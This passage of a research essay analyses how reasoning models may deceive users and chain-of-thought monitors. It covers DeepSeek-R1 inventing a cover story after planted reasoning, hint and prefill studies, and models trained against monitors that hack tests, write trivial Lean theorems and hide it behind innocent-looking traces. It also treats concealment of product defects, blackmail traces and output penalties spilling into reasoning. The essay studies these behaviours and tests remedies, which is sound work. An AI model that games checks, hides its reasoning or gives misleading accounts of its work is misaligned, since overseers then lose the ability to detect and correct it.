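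The user therefore appears to be deceived, while a monitor that reads the trace learns what the model is hiding. This holds even if we treat the trace-writer and the answerer as two agents. When a hint is in the prompt, the trace-writer might not have known that the answerer would follow it. Here, whoever wrote the explanation had read both the planted reason and the plan to conceal it, so they did not omit the reason out of ignorance.

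A hateful inner monologue in a private space resembles a scene from fiction, so the model may have been playing a part. If so, the user would still get a false explanation, but the case would be weaker evidence of what the model does when nobody has planted reasoning for it to continue.

### Concealment as a different perspective

The second case study began with the same prompt and planted passage. The model chose Curie, Turing, Bohr, McClintock and Tesla. It wrote in its reasoning that the user wouldn't see its thoughts about Einstein, so the list would look like a standard selection. In its answer, the model attributed Einstein's omission to a focus on diverse fields and under-recognised work.

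When the user asked about Einstein, the model called the list "intentionally provocative" in its new trace and planned to present the omission "honestly" as a deliberate choice that would start a discussion. It then told the user much the same thing. In the new trace, it did not mention hatred or a need to hide anything.

A monitor that read only this second trace could easily be misled by the story. Reading the whole conversation would make that less likely, because the monitor would find the planted passage and the earlier remark about what the user would not see.

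Even a misled monitor would probably not be deceived under the definition, because the model had been told in the system prompt that nobody else could read its thinking.

It is harder to say than in the first case whether the model deceived the user. The account in the second trace had already appeared in the first answer, so the model may have picked it up from there and come to act on it. The account is also partly true, since the model left Einstein out deliberately. One way to find out would be to ask next for the five greatest physicists of the century, because diversity of fields is no reason to leave Einstein off that list. If the model included him, it would be acting as though its explanation were true. Leaving him out again would mean it was acting on the planted instruction, and we would have better grounds for saying that it did not believe what it told the user.

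### Candid reasoning that the model wrote itself

Models can be more candid in their traces than in their answers even without planted text. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) revisited his keyword search for only the 10,506 responses that chose the hinted wrong option. Hint-related words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of these cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

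Young also read more than 60 of these responses. The models that most often left out the hint usually answered with just a letter, which omits the reason but doesn't give a false one.

Some answers gave a false explanation for the model's choice. On a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. In its answer, it defended the hinted option, D, by arguing that these patients' dilute urine leaves fewer minerals to encrust the catheter, an argument that appeared nowhere in the trace. In another case, gpt-oss-120b's trace included a plan not to say that the option it was choosing was false, "to avoid confusion".

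These answers come closer to the case studies, but Young leaves open whether the models were deliberately filtering out the hint or just writing a tidy answer. The reader's position also differs, because whoever wrote Young's prompts already knew about the hint in them, whereas a user who asks for a list of scientists has no way of knowing what is in the trace.

### A trace that misleads the answerer

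If the trace-writer and the answerer are separate agents, the trace-writer can also deceive the answerer. It would be hard to mislead the answerer about what the prompt says, because the answerer reads the prompt too. It would be easier to mislead it about things it can learn only from the trace, such as the result of a long calculation.

Suppose a company asks which of two suppliers will be cheaper over ten years. The trace-writer does the calculation, and the answerer cannot repeat it. Supplier A is cheaper in 70% of such cases. The answerer gets a reward of 1 for recommending the cheaper supplier, while the trace-writer gets a reward of 1 whenever the recommendation is A.

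The trace-writer does best by always reporting that A is cheaper, which earns it 1, while honest reports would earn it 0.7. The answerer does best by following the report, which is right 70% of the time. If a recommendation of A were guaranteed, honest reports would also earn the trace-writer 1, so it always reports A in order to get that recommendation.

In the other 30% of cases, the trace-writer's report ignores the figures, and the answerer believes a falsehood that the trace-writer does not believe. The trace-writer has deceived the answerer, who sincerely passes the error on to the company.

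The one-agent model cannot represent this because it has no separate sender and receiver. A single agent might forget a calculation and rely on its notes, but both of its decisions would serve the same goals, so it would gain nothing by fooling itself. A monitor that checked only whether the trace and the answer disagree would also miss the problem, since the two agree.

### The experimenter as author

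The planted passage in the case studies contains a falsehood of this type. It presents leaving out Einstein as the model's own decision, but the experimenter wrote the passage. DeepSeek-R1 continued as if the decision were its own. Still, the trace-writer cannot be the sender of a passage it didn't write. In a causal game, planting a text overrides the trace-writer's policy, so we can't learn from the text what that policy is for.

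This is true even if the model first wrote the words itself. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes replacing the reasoning of a model that makes navigation decisions from images. The researchers took one trace the model had written, which reported a right-turn exit sign, and planted it in every navigation example. The model had written the words about one scene, but the researchers applied them to all the others.

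The natural solution is to add the experimenter to the diagram as another agent whose goal is to learn how the model reacts. Whether the experimenter deceives the answerer depends on what the answerer believes about whoever wrote the planted reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* offers a little evidence on this. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents and placed a passage against Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt or the trace. Lincoln was missing from the list every time.

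The list therefore did not depend on who seemed to have made the decision, and the behavioural test gives us no reason to say that a belief about this influenced the list. The explanation did vary with where the passage appeared. When the passage was in the user's message, the model's explanation was that the user had asked it to leave Lincoln out. When it was in either of the other places, the explanation gave invented historical criteria. Perhaps a belief about the source influenced the explanation, or perhaps the model more readily mentions what the user can already see.

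The model wrote the rest of each trace, including the plan for a cover story. If we treat the trace-writer and the answerer as two agents, we can credit those parts to the trace-writer. In the first case study, however, those parts plainly stated what the writer of the explanation was to conceal. The experimenter may have misled the model, and the model seems to have misled the user, but neither case study clearly shows a trace-writer misleading an answerer.

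### From planted text to the model's own reasoning

A model may notice that planted text is not its own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that argued against a preference the model had expressed consistently, such as one for indie games over blockbusters. When they asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether anyone had inserted text, it said yes in about 35% of these cases, and it never said yes about text it had written itself. With the strongest prompting, the detection rate rose to 95%. The model returned to its usual preference 49% of the time, often without identifying the text as foreign. Wang and colleagues could not edit Claude's hidden reasoning, so they put the text in a thinking block in the visible response, which may have made it easier to spot.

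This makes non-disclosure harder to interpret. A model that recognised the hatred of humans as someone else's and declined to present it as its own reason would be giving a fairly accurate account, but the judge's criteria would count against it. The first case study is different, because in its trace the model recalled the resentment as its own.

Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into reasoning traces that led to blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces hardly changed how often the models committed blackmail. When the researchers instead had the model generate a sentence with the same meaning at that point, the effect was much larger, and some types of sentence stopped the blackmail altogether.

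The planted passages about Einstein had a large effect even though the experimenters wrote them. This is probably because the passages named an item and included an instruction to leave it out, while the sentences about blackmail only raised a consideration. Experiments with planted text can therefore lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how much a model's own thoughts influence it.

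An influence may also be harder for a model to disclose when the model wrote the reasoning itself. Macar and colleagues collected reasoning traces that were affected by a hint but never mentioned it, then copied more and more of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, not because of any single sentence. Unlike a model given a planted passage, a model asked to explain such an answer would have no specific passage to point to.

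The planted experiment is good evidence that these models can act on one reason and give the user another, but much weaker evidence of how often they do so when the reason is their own. A more direct test would collect many unedited traces, keep those in which the model wrote down a reason it might withhold from the user, and then ask it to explain its answer. Young's responses provide suitable traces, but he compared them with the original answers and did not ask the models for an explanation afterwards.

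## Reasoning rewarded for passing a monitor

None of the experiments with hints or planted text rewarded a model for the content of its trace, so it was hard to show that an omission served any purpose. Developers can give omissions a purpose by basing part of the reward on a monitor's verdict. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, OpenAI found in March 2025 that training against a monitor of the trace can produce obfuscated reasoning, in which the bad behaviour continues but the monitor cannot detect it. Penalising outputs alone can have a similar effect, as the section "Separate models for the reasoning and the answer" explains.

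### Trivial theorems after plausible reasoning

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate mathematical statements from English into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The model wrote a reasoning trace and then a theorem statement, with the placeholder "sorry" where the proof would go.

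A faithful translation is hard to write, but a theorem that states only "True" always compiles and contains none of the original mathematics. Three rewards applied to each response:

- The compiler's reward was 1 if the Lean code compiled and 0 if not.
- The format reward was 1 if the response had one trace followed by one block of code.
- The monitor's reward was higher if the monitor found no sign in the trace that the model intended an unfaithful translation. The monitor, another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, read the English statement and the trace but never the code.

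A separate judge model compared the English with the Lean code to find out which translations were faithful. A translation that compiled but was unfaithful counted as a hack.

One problem asked for a proof that the average of three positive numbers is at least the cube root of their product. In its trace, the model named the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, explained it for two numbers and wrote that it would apply it step by step. It then produced three theorems that each stated only "True", one of them named "AM_GM_inequality", and the monitor approved the trace.

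Anwar and colleagues compared several combinations of rewards. The figures below are averages over the last 100 of 1,000 training steps in two runs:

| Reward, besides format | Hacks | Faithful and compiles | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Compiler and monitor's approval | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| The same, plus mutual information | 25.8% | 23.3% | 51.2% |
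| Compiler, approval, and accuracy of the monitor's verdict | 6.3% | 31.9% | 80.8% |
| Compiler and judge together | 7.2% | 34.1% | 78.7% |

Rewarding the monitor's approval made the translations worse. The same thing happened with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, which hacked 83.2% of the time when only the compiler's reward counted and 97.6% when the monitor's approval also counted.

### What the monitor's reward changed

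Most of the fall in the monitor's accuracy, from 16.0% to 0.8%, follows from the rise in hacking rather than from the traces becoming more misleading. A monitor that approved every response would be right only about the ones that weren't hacks, so it would have scored about 15% in the first case and 2% in the second, close to the real monitor's accuracy both times.

A better measure is the share of hacks that the monitor caught. Anwar and colleagues don't report it for these runs, but it must lie between (A − (1 − h))/h and A/h, where h is the hacking rate and A is the monitor's accuracy. The lower limit assumes the monitor was right about every response that wasn't a hack, and the upper limit assumes it was wrong about all of them.

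The researchers also ran the experiment on two other tasks. In one, the model wrote Python programs and could see two of the three tests for each, so it could hack by writing code that passed only those two. In the other, it solved mathematics problems for a grader that accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. The approximate limits are:

| Task | Hacks caught, task reward only | Hacks caught, approval also rewarded |
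|---|---|---|
| Lean translation | 1–19% | Under 1% |
| Mathematics problems | 31–32% | 3–7% |
| Python programs | 92–97% | 1–40% |

The Python result is the clearest. Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval led the monitor to miss most hacks, when it could otherwise detect nearly every one from the trace. In the Lean experiment, the monitor missed most hacks even without this reward, so the reward cannot be the whole reason for the misleading traces.

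*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers alone can make reasoning traces easier to monitor, probably because the model's reasoning patterns become narrower and more predictable.

### How reward selects a misleading trace

Suppose the compiler's reward and the monitor's approval are each worth 1, and that an honest attempt compiles 43% of the time. That is about the rate the Qwen model reached when its reward also depended on the judge. The average rewards for three kinds of response are then:

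| Response | Compiler only | Compiler and approval | Accurate verdict also rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt, described accurately | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.43 |
| Trivial theorem, admitted in the trace | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Trivial theorem after a trace about a faithful translation | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When the reward depends only on the compiler, a trivial theorem scores higher than an honest attempt, whatever the trace contains. If the monitor's approval is also rewarded, the honest attempt scores higher than a trivial theorem with a trace that reveals the hack, but a trivial theorem with a misleading trace scores highest.

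If the model happens to write a trivial theorem after a respectable-looking trace, GRPO reinforces that combination because it gets a higher reward than the alternatives. This doesn't require the model to have any concept of the monitor or a plan to fool it, so its traces may not contain anything like DeepSeek-R1's plan for a cover story about Einstein.

The Python runs followed the order in the table. For about the first 400 steps, the model hacked less. Then it began to write traces that the monitor approved even when the code was a hack, and the hacking returned.

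One of the mathematics responses also looks more like a habit than a plan. The model correctly calculated 285,714 in its trace, then gave −285,714 as its final answer. The grader would have accepted either. A model that had learned to put a minus sign in front of its answers would do this, whereas a model scheming to get a wrong answer past the monitor would have had no reason to change a correct one.

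In the last column of the table, the reward rises by 1 if the monitor's verdict is correct and falls by 1 if it is wrong. The honest attempt then scores highest and the misleading hack lowest. In the Lean experiment, this kind of reward cut hacking from 98.4% to 6.3%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) also finds that training with monitor-based rewards generally made traces easier to monitor. Such rewards are therefore not harmful in themselves, and their effect depends largely on whether they favour the monitor's approval or its accuracy.

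### Rewarding traces that carry information

To reward accurate verdicts, developers need to know which outputs are hacks, at least during training. Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that needs no such labels. It measures how much the trace helps to predict the output, a quantity known as conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = E[log π(o | x, z) − log π(o | x)],

where X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output, and π gives the model's own probabilities. The difference is large when an output is much more likely after its own trace than it is in general.

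The second term is hard to calculate exactly because it averages over every trace the model could have written. The researchers average instead over the 16 traces that GRPO generates for each prompt. The estimate for response i is

Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log[(1/16) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ)].

They divide this by the length of the output, then multiply it by a constant and cap the result.

If all 16 traces are vague remarks about a famous inequality and "True" is about equally likely after each, a response that states "True" has an estimate close to zero. The model gets more reward by deciding details in the trace that then appear in its code. The reward therefore discourages both trivial theorems and uninformative traces.

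In the Lean experiment, adding this reward cut hacking from 98.4% to 25.8%, even though the monitor's approval still counted. Another model rated the traces from 0 to 4. Its ratings of how fully they covered the reasoning rose from 0.97 to 2.47. Its ratings of how easy they were to follow stayed close to 4 throughout, so even the misleading traces had been readable.

The model admitted some of the remaining hacks in its trace. When translating a theorem about polynomials of any degree, for example, it fixed the degree at 5 and wrote that this significantly distorted the original statement. The monitor flagged it. But the monitor's overall accuracy of 51.2% doesn't show that most remaining hacks were visible. About half the translations in these runs failed to compile, and if those count as honest attempts, a monitor that approved everything would have scored about 74%.

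A model could earn the new reward by copying its output into its trace. Complete copies of the code appeared in 53% of the Lean traces, compared with none when the reward came from the compiler and judge together. Removing the copied text left the monitor's accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.6%. Anwar and colleagues think the model was mostly using its trace to draft the code, which seems plausible because it sometimes corrected a draft before answering.

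### Informative but misleading

Mutual information measures how much a reader could learn from a trace if the reader knew what the model's words implied about its output. It doesn't depend on whether those words are true in their ordinary sense. In this invented example, the model describes its translation as either faithful or trivial, and each cell gives the probability of a combination:

| | Faithful code | Trivial code |
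|---|---|---|
| Trace describes a faithful translation | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Trace describes a trivial one | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each row and each column adds up to 0.5, so if the trace and the code were unrelated, every cell would be 0.25. Measured in bits, the mutual information is

2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28.

A reader who takes the trace literally is right 80% of the time. Now suppose the model swaps the two descriptions:

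| | Faithful code | Trivial code |
|---|---|---|
| Trace describes a faithful translation | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Trace describes a trivial one | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The sum contains the same four terms in a different order, so the mutual information is still 0.28 bits. A reader who knows about the swap is still right 80% of the time, but a literal reader is now right only 20% of the time, which is worse than chance.

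The reward does not favor either arrangement. In the first, the estimate is positive for a response whose description matches its code, log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47, and negative for a mismatched one, log(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. After the swap, mismatched responses have the positive estimate. Training therefore tends to strengthen whichever convention the model already follows. This gives some protection to a model that starts out using words in their ordinary sense, but may not protect one that has already learned to mislead.

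A trace can also carry information about the wrong thing. If Y is the property that the monitor looks for, such as whether the code is a hack, and Y depends only on the prompt and the output, Anwar and colleagues show that

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The second term on the right covers everything else about the output. Suppose a trace determines the variable names but gives no information about whether the theorem is trivial. It has positive mutual information with the code but is useless to this monitor. Anwar and colleagues therefore call mutual information between trace and output necessary but not sufficient for a trace to help a monitor.

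They found signs of the same problem in another experiment, which trained models to solve simple equations and gave them an extra reward when a monitor that read their traces predicted a wrong answer. Adding the mutual-information reward to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model made the monitor more accurate, but the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the traces. In one run with a smaller model, the mutual information was far higher than in any other run, yet the monitor rejected nearly every trace because the model had encoded its reasoning in a form the monitor could not follow. The model also became very bad at solving the equations.

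### Repairing three models

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use mutual information as the objective of a separate training stage, with no reward for the task or for a monitor's verdict. They avoid rewarding accurate verdicts partly because earlier attempts to do so brought limited and inconsistent gains, and partly because developers often cannot predict which kinds of misbehaviour they will need to detect.

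They also add a safeguard against private codes. The training penalises changes in which outputs follow a given trace, using a measure called χ² divergence. In the invented example, faithful code follows the description "faithful" 80% of the time before the swap and 20% of the time after it, which gives a divergence of

(0.2 − 0.8)²/0.8 + (0.8 − 0.2)²/0.2 = 0.45 + 1.8 = 2.25.

In two of their three experiments, the researchers allowed a divergence of 0.4 for each output, so a change as large as this would incur a heavy penalty. But the divergence is measured from the model as it was at the start of this stage. If that model already writes hacks after innocent-looking traces, the penalty also discourages changes to that behavior.

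The first of the three models was gpt-oss-120b, which had already been trained to shorten its traces. That training had lowered its average score for complete and readable reasoning on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in trace length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

The second was a Qwen model that had learned to hack Python tests while its reward depended partly on a monitor's verdict. The third was a copy of gpt-oss-120b that had to answer customers' questions about faulty products. Its developers had first trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal defects, then on others that described a monitor and said the model would be shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The training never rewarded or penalised its reasoning traces, but the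 model still learned to make them less revealing.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Python programs** | | |
| Hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other programs | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| **Customer questions about defects** | | |
| Denials of the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

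These figures report the amount of hacking separately from the share of hacks caught, so they avoid the problem with accuracy in the earlier Lean results. Undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all Python responses to about 17%. Most of that improvement came from less hacking, because the monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the remaining hacks.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways such training can work. The model may behave as before but reveal what it is doing in its trace ("revelation"), or its reasoning may change, and its behaviour as a result ("replacement"). By combining traces and answers from before and after the training, they found that the gain in correct Python programs came mainly from replacement. After training, the model wrote traces that the original model would also have followed with correct code. We would expect this from a penalty that keeps the link between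 trace and output fixed while letting the traces change.

Bakker and Anwar (2026) also report, in their summary of the work, that the answers became more consistent with the traces in every setting. Researchers had deliberately created the faults in all three models, so it is uncertain whether the method would repair faults that arise in ordinary training.

### Is a trace addressed to anyone?

One objection to calling any of this deception is that a reasoning trace is private working and asserts nothing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes the trace as a private space where the model learns in training that it can think whatever it wants without punishment. Korbak and colleagues similarly compare traces to activations, because training on outcomes shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer. On this view, reading a trace as a statement to a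 monitor about how the model reached its answer is a mistake, just as it would be a mistake to accuse the model's activations of lying.

The opposing view is that a trace becomes a message once a reader's verdict affects the reward. Training then favours text for its effect on the reader, whether or not it helps the model reach an answer. The trace is no longer the private space that OpenAI describes, because the model can lose reward for what it writes there. Developers can also cause this by accident (see "Accidental grading of reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI").

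The first position seems right about training that rewards only outcomes, but it describes how some developers train their models, not a permanent property of traces. It also relies too heavily on assertion. Deception is defined by intended influence and does not require an assertion. In the war game, for example, S deceives R by taking up a defensive position, without asserting anything.

A trace can serve as both working and a message. Replacing a trace, as in the arithmetic experiments, shows whether it serves as working. Retraining the model with a different reward for the monitor's verdict shows whether it serves as a message, and the Python traces did by this test. The Lean traces that preceded trivial theorems show little sign of being useful as working, since the code did not follow the translation they described.

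A model that no longer receives any reward is a harder case for the second position. After training, it may keep writing the kind of trace that used to win approval, even if no monitor is present. If nobody reads the trace, nobody is deceived. If a monitor does read it, the trace still has its form because earlier monitors approved similar ones, so it makes sense to treat the model and its training together as the sender, as in the causal test for counting agents.

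### Verdicts on the monitored training

When the monitor approves a hacked Python program, it acts as though the model made a genuine attempt at the task, which is false. It would presumably have rejected the program if it had detected the hack, since its job was to catch hacks.

In the one-agent model, we check the intention condition by comparing a misleading trace with a candid one. In the earlier table, a hack earns 2 with a misleading trace and 1 with a candid one. If approval were guaranteed, both would earn 2 and the misleading trace would have no advantage. By Ward and colleagues' test, the agent therefore wrote the misleading trace to get approval.

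The researchers in effect tested guaranteed approval by training on the task reward alone. The two are equivalent because guaranteed approval would add the same amount to every response's reward, which would cancel out when GRPO compares responses. In the Python runs trained this way, the monitor caught at least 92% of the hacks, compared with at most 40% when the reward depended on approval. The traces hid the hacks because hiding them won approval. The experiments with hints lacked this evidence of motive.

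The remaining condition is that the agent doesn't believe φ. If the agent writes a reassuring trace whether or not its program is a hack, it has no belief either way in the behavioural sense, so it doesn't believe φ. In the same way, S has no belief about its own strength when it always defends. All the conditions hold, so the agent deceives the monitor even though it never planned to.

The Lean case is a more vivid example but weaker evidence. The monitor missed at least four-fifths of the hacks even when the model got no reward for its approval, so many of the misleading traces might have appeared without that reward. The monitor also had to judge only whether the trace revealed an intention to translate unfaithfully. In the example about the average of three numbers, its answer of no was strictly correct, but anyone who took that answer as assurance about the code would have a false belief.

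The monitor is still deceived here if we divide the system into two agents. The causal test gives little reason to divide it, because adding the two rewards together makes the trace respond to both, as in arrangement (c). If we do treat the trace-writer as a separate agent, it wants only the monitor's approval. It writes before the program exists and may not know that the answerer will hack the tests. In the hint experiments, such ignorance could make a false trace a sincere mistake, but this trace-writer would write the same reassuring text even if it knew that a hack was coming. It therefore has no sincere belief in φ to excuse it, and it is itself deceiving the monitor. The answerer does not deceive the monitor, because it sends the monitor nothing.

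There is much less reason to think these models deceived their users. A user who sees only that a theorem called "AM_GM_inequality" compiles may well assume it states the inequality. But the compiler would have accepted any valid name, and no reward depended on what a user believed.

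## Separate models for the reasoning and the answer

After OpenAI found that training against a monitor of the trace can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour, it proposed training only against monitors that see the output, so that the model would not be rewarded for an innocent-looking trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that this precaution is not enough. In an effect the researchers call feedback spillover, penalising a model for mentioning something in its output also made the model mention it less in its trace, which they never graded.

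### A penalty that reached the trace

The team first described the effect in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model read which objects set off a detector and had to predict whether a new object would too. Each use of the word "detector" in its final output reduced its reward, up to a limit. In some runs, the word disappeared from the trace as well.

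A model that stops using one word isn't necessarily hiding anything, since it can call the detector something else. The other puzzle came closer to misbehaviour. The model saw a grid of zeros and ones, had to find the size of the largest island of ones, and submitted its answer by running a program called verifier.py. The researchers had added a random number to the answer stored in that program, so a correct count always failed. To pass, the model had to open the file and read the stored answer, or rewrite the file. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, read the model's explanations of its commands, but not the commands or the trace. The model lost reward when the judge could tell that the model was reading the file.

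Early in training, the model openly mentioned the stored answer in its traces. Later, it worked through the grid again as though it had never seen the file. The researchers also applied the judge's measure to the traces, without using the result in training. A higher score means more open discussion of the file, and the traces scored about 0.32 without the penalty and 0.13 with it. The model passed 93.8% of the time without the penalty and 82.6% with it. In one run that lasted four times as long, the score fell to 0.05 and the model passed 87% of the time, so hiding the file may reduce accuracy less than it appeared to in the shorter runs.

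### Two routes from the penalty to the trace

The researchers explain spillover with the policy gradient, the rule that turns rewards into changes in a model's weights. For a prompt x, the model writes a trace c with probability p_θ(c | x) and then an output o with probability p_θ(o | x, c). The reward depends only on the output and is the sum of a task reward, r_task, and a penalty, r_pen, which is zero or negative. The expected reward is

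J(θ) = Σ p_θ(c | x) · p_θ(o | x, c) · (r_task + r_pen),

where the sum runs over all traces and outputs. For any probability p, ∇p = p · ∇log p, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The gradient is therefore

∇J = E[(r_task + r_pen) · (g_trace + g_output)],

where g_trace = ∇log p_θ(c | x) is the change in the weights that would make this trace more likely, and g_output = ∇log p_θ(o | x, c) is the change that would make this output more likely after this trace.

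Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and the penalty appears in two of them:

- r_pen · g_trace makes a trace less likely if a penalised output followed it. The researchers call the result conditional spillover, because the model conditions its later tokens on its earlier ones.
- r_pen · g_output makes the penalised output itself less likely. This is what the developers wanted, but the same weights also produce the trace, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may start to make everything it writes look safe. The researchers call this parametric spillover.

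A penalty on the trace gives the answer no systematic push, but a penalty on the output does push the trace, provided that some traces lead to penalised outputs more often than others. If K(c) is the average penalty on the outputs that follow trace c, the average push is

Σ p_θ(c | x) · K(c) · ∇log p_θ(c | x),

which is zero when K(c) is the same for every trace.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model always submits the right answer, for a reward of 1, and that mentioning the file in the output reduces the reward by 2. The output mentions the file 80% of the time after a trace that mentions it, and 10% of the time after a trace that doesn't. The average reward is then 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 with the first kind of trace and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with the second. Training therefore favours traces that don't mention the file, even though nobody has graded a trace.

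Conditional spillover therefore requires the trace to influence the output. If a model's traces didn't affect its outputs, just as the working didn't affect GPT-3.5-turbo's sums, it wouldn't have conditional spillover, but it could still have parametric spillover.

### Changing the rewards and dividing the weights

Each route suggests its own remedy. Conditional spillover comes from a single term of the update, r_pen · g_trace, so the researchers delete it. They call this reward targeting. The update becomes

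r_task · g_trace + (r_task + r_pen) · g_output.

Parametric spillover comes from the shared weights, so the other remedy is to use two models. One model, the "mind", writes the trace, and a separate model, the "face", reads it and writes the output. The researchers credit the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had called it "Shoggoth+Face". If the weights are θ_m for the mind and θ_f for the face, the updates are

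- mind: (r_task + r_pen) · ∇log p_θm(c | x)
- face: (r_task + r_pen) · ∇log p_θf(o | x, c)

The gradient that makes penalised outputs less likely now changes only the face's weights. But the mind's reward still includes the penalty, so conditional spillover remains unless the researchers also use reward targeting, which trains the mind on r_task alone.

For example, the model might read the stored answer, mention this in its trace, submit the right number and mention the file again in its output. In the update that follows, the task reward is 1 and the penalty is −2.

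| Training | Weight on the trace's gradient | Weight on the output's gradient | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | One |
| Reward targeting | 1 | −1 | One |
| Mind and face | −1 | −1 | Two |
| Both remedies | 1 | −1 | Two |

Ordinary training makes the candid trace less likely, even though the trace led to the right answer. Reward targeting makes the trace more likely while still discouraging the output that followed it.

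A trace that leads to the right answer gets +1 whether it is candid or silent. Every answer in the invented example is right, so targeted training favours neither trace. Targeting removes a pressure to be silent without adding a pressure to be open. It also gives up one way of raising the total reward, because ordinary training can avoid the penalty by changing the trace, whereas targeted training can avoid it only by changing the output.

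In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues separate their gradients in much the same way. They apply the reward for informative traces only to the trace's tokens, and they apply the penalty for changing the output that follows a given trace only to the output's tokens. Because one model produces both the trace and the output, an update aimed at one can still affect the other through the shared weights.

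Using a second model takes more memory and computation, because the computer has to hold both sets of weights and the face has to process the whole text so far before it can begin. According to the researchers, this at most doubles the computation needed for ordinary generation. In their early experiments on the island puzzle, runs with two models of the same size took 30% longer. They suggest that a smaller model could serve as the face, because the face's job is easier.

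### Results in three environments

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* tests the remedies in three environments and averages the results over ten runs.

In the first, Qwen3-8B solves a puzzle through a terminal, and again the only reliable way to pass is to read the answer from the program that checks it. One version penalises the word "verifier" in the output. Another uses a language model as a judge to penalise outputs that mention reading the program.

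In the second, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factors the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8. The penalty applies if the output contains the derivative written out in full. The prompt includes examples that use the product rule to avoid this step, but the model does not follow them without training.

In the third, Qwen3-4B answers questions that come with a hint, such as a remark that a professor gave the correct answer. The researchers choose the correct answer at random, so the model can do well only by using the hint. A judge penalises outputs that mention the hint.

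The detection rate in the table is the share of traces flagged by the test behind each penalty. The training reward is the task reward plus the penalty, so it is not a success rate. The figures are approximate.

| Environment and penalty | Penalty, ordinary training: reward | Penalty, ordinary training: detection rate | Penalty, both remedies: reward | Penalty, both remedies: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
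| Terminal, the word "verifier" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Terminal, judge | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Polynomials | 1.0 | Near 0 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Questions with hints | High | Low | Near 0 | Similar to training without a penalty |

The penalty caused spillover every time. In the terminal environment, the two remedies together removed the spillover without lowering the reward. The result with the judge is less impressive than the one with the word, because the detection rate was only 0.17 even without the penalty. A monitor would have missed most of the cheating with or without the penalty.

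In the polynomial environment, the remedies restored most of the written-out derivatives at the same reward. But this environment is an odd test of monitoring, because the penalised behaviour is writing something down. If the derivative is missing from both texts, the model has stopped doing what the penalty discourages, so nothing is being hidden. The researchers accept that this is a change in how the model reasons and not obfuscation.

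The questions with hints are a better test, because a high task reward shows that the model used the hint. Under ordinary training with the penalty, the model used the hint but mentioned it much less often in its trace. Either remedy alone preserved more of the mentions but reduced the reward somewhat. Together, they restored the mentions to about the level seen without a penalty, but the reward fell almost to zero. This could mean that the answers were wrong, or that they were right and the penalty cancelled the task reward. A developer would not want to use the model in either case.

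Monitoring therefore improved in two of the three environments without any loss of performance. The paper's abstract describes the remedies as a Pareto improvement, meaning they make something better and nothing worse. That description fits the first two environments but not the third.

### How general is spillover?

The experiments use small models and rewards designed to produce the effect. A commenter on the research note pointed out that cheating in the island puzzle takes little or no reasoning, that the model trains on a single task and can learn task-specific tricks, and that honest attempts never succeed. The researchers agreed but replied that they had not needed to search for the effect. Both word penalties were the first they tried, although they needed a few attempts to write a prompt that made the judge behave sensibly.

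Another commenter expected spillover to be weaker in models that distinguish more sharply between a trace and a response, since a small model may treat both as one long reply. He proposed telling a model that it might lose reward for admitting something in its output, but not for admitting it in its trace. That experiment would help to separate the two routes, because a clear instruction could reduce parametric spillover, but ordinary training would still reinforce whichever traces led to unpenalised outputs.

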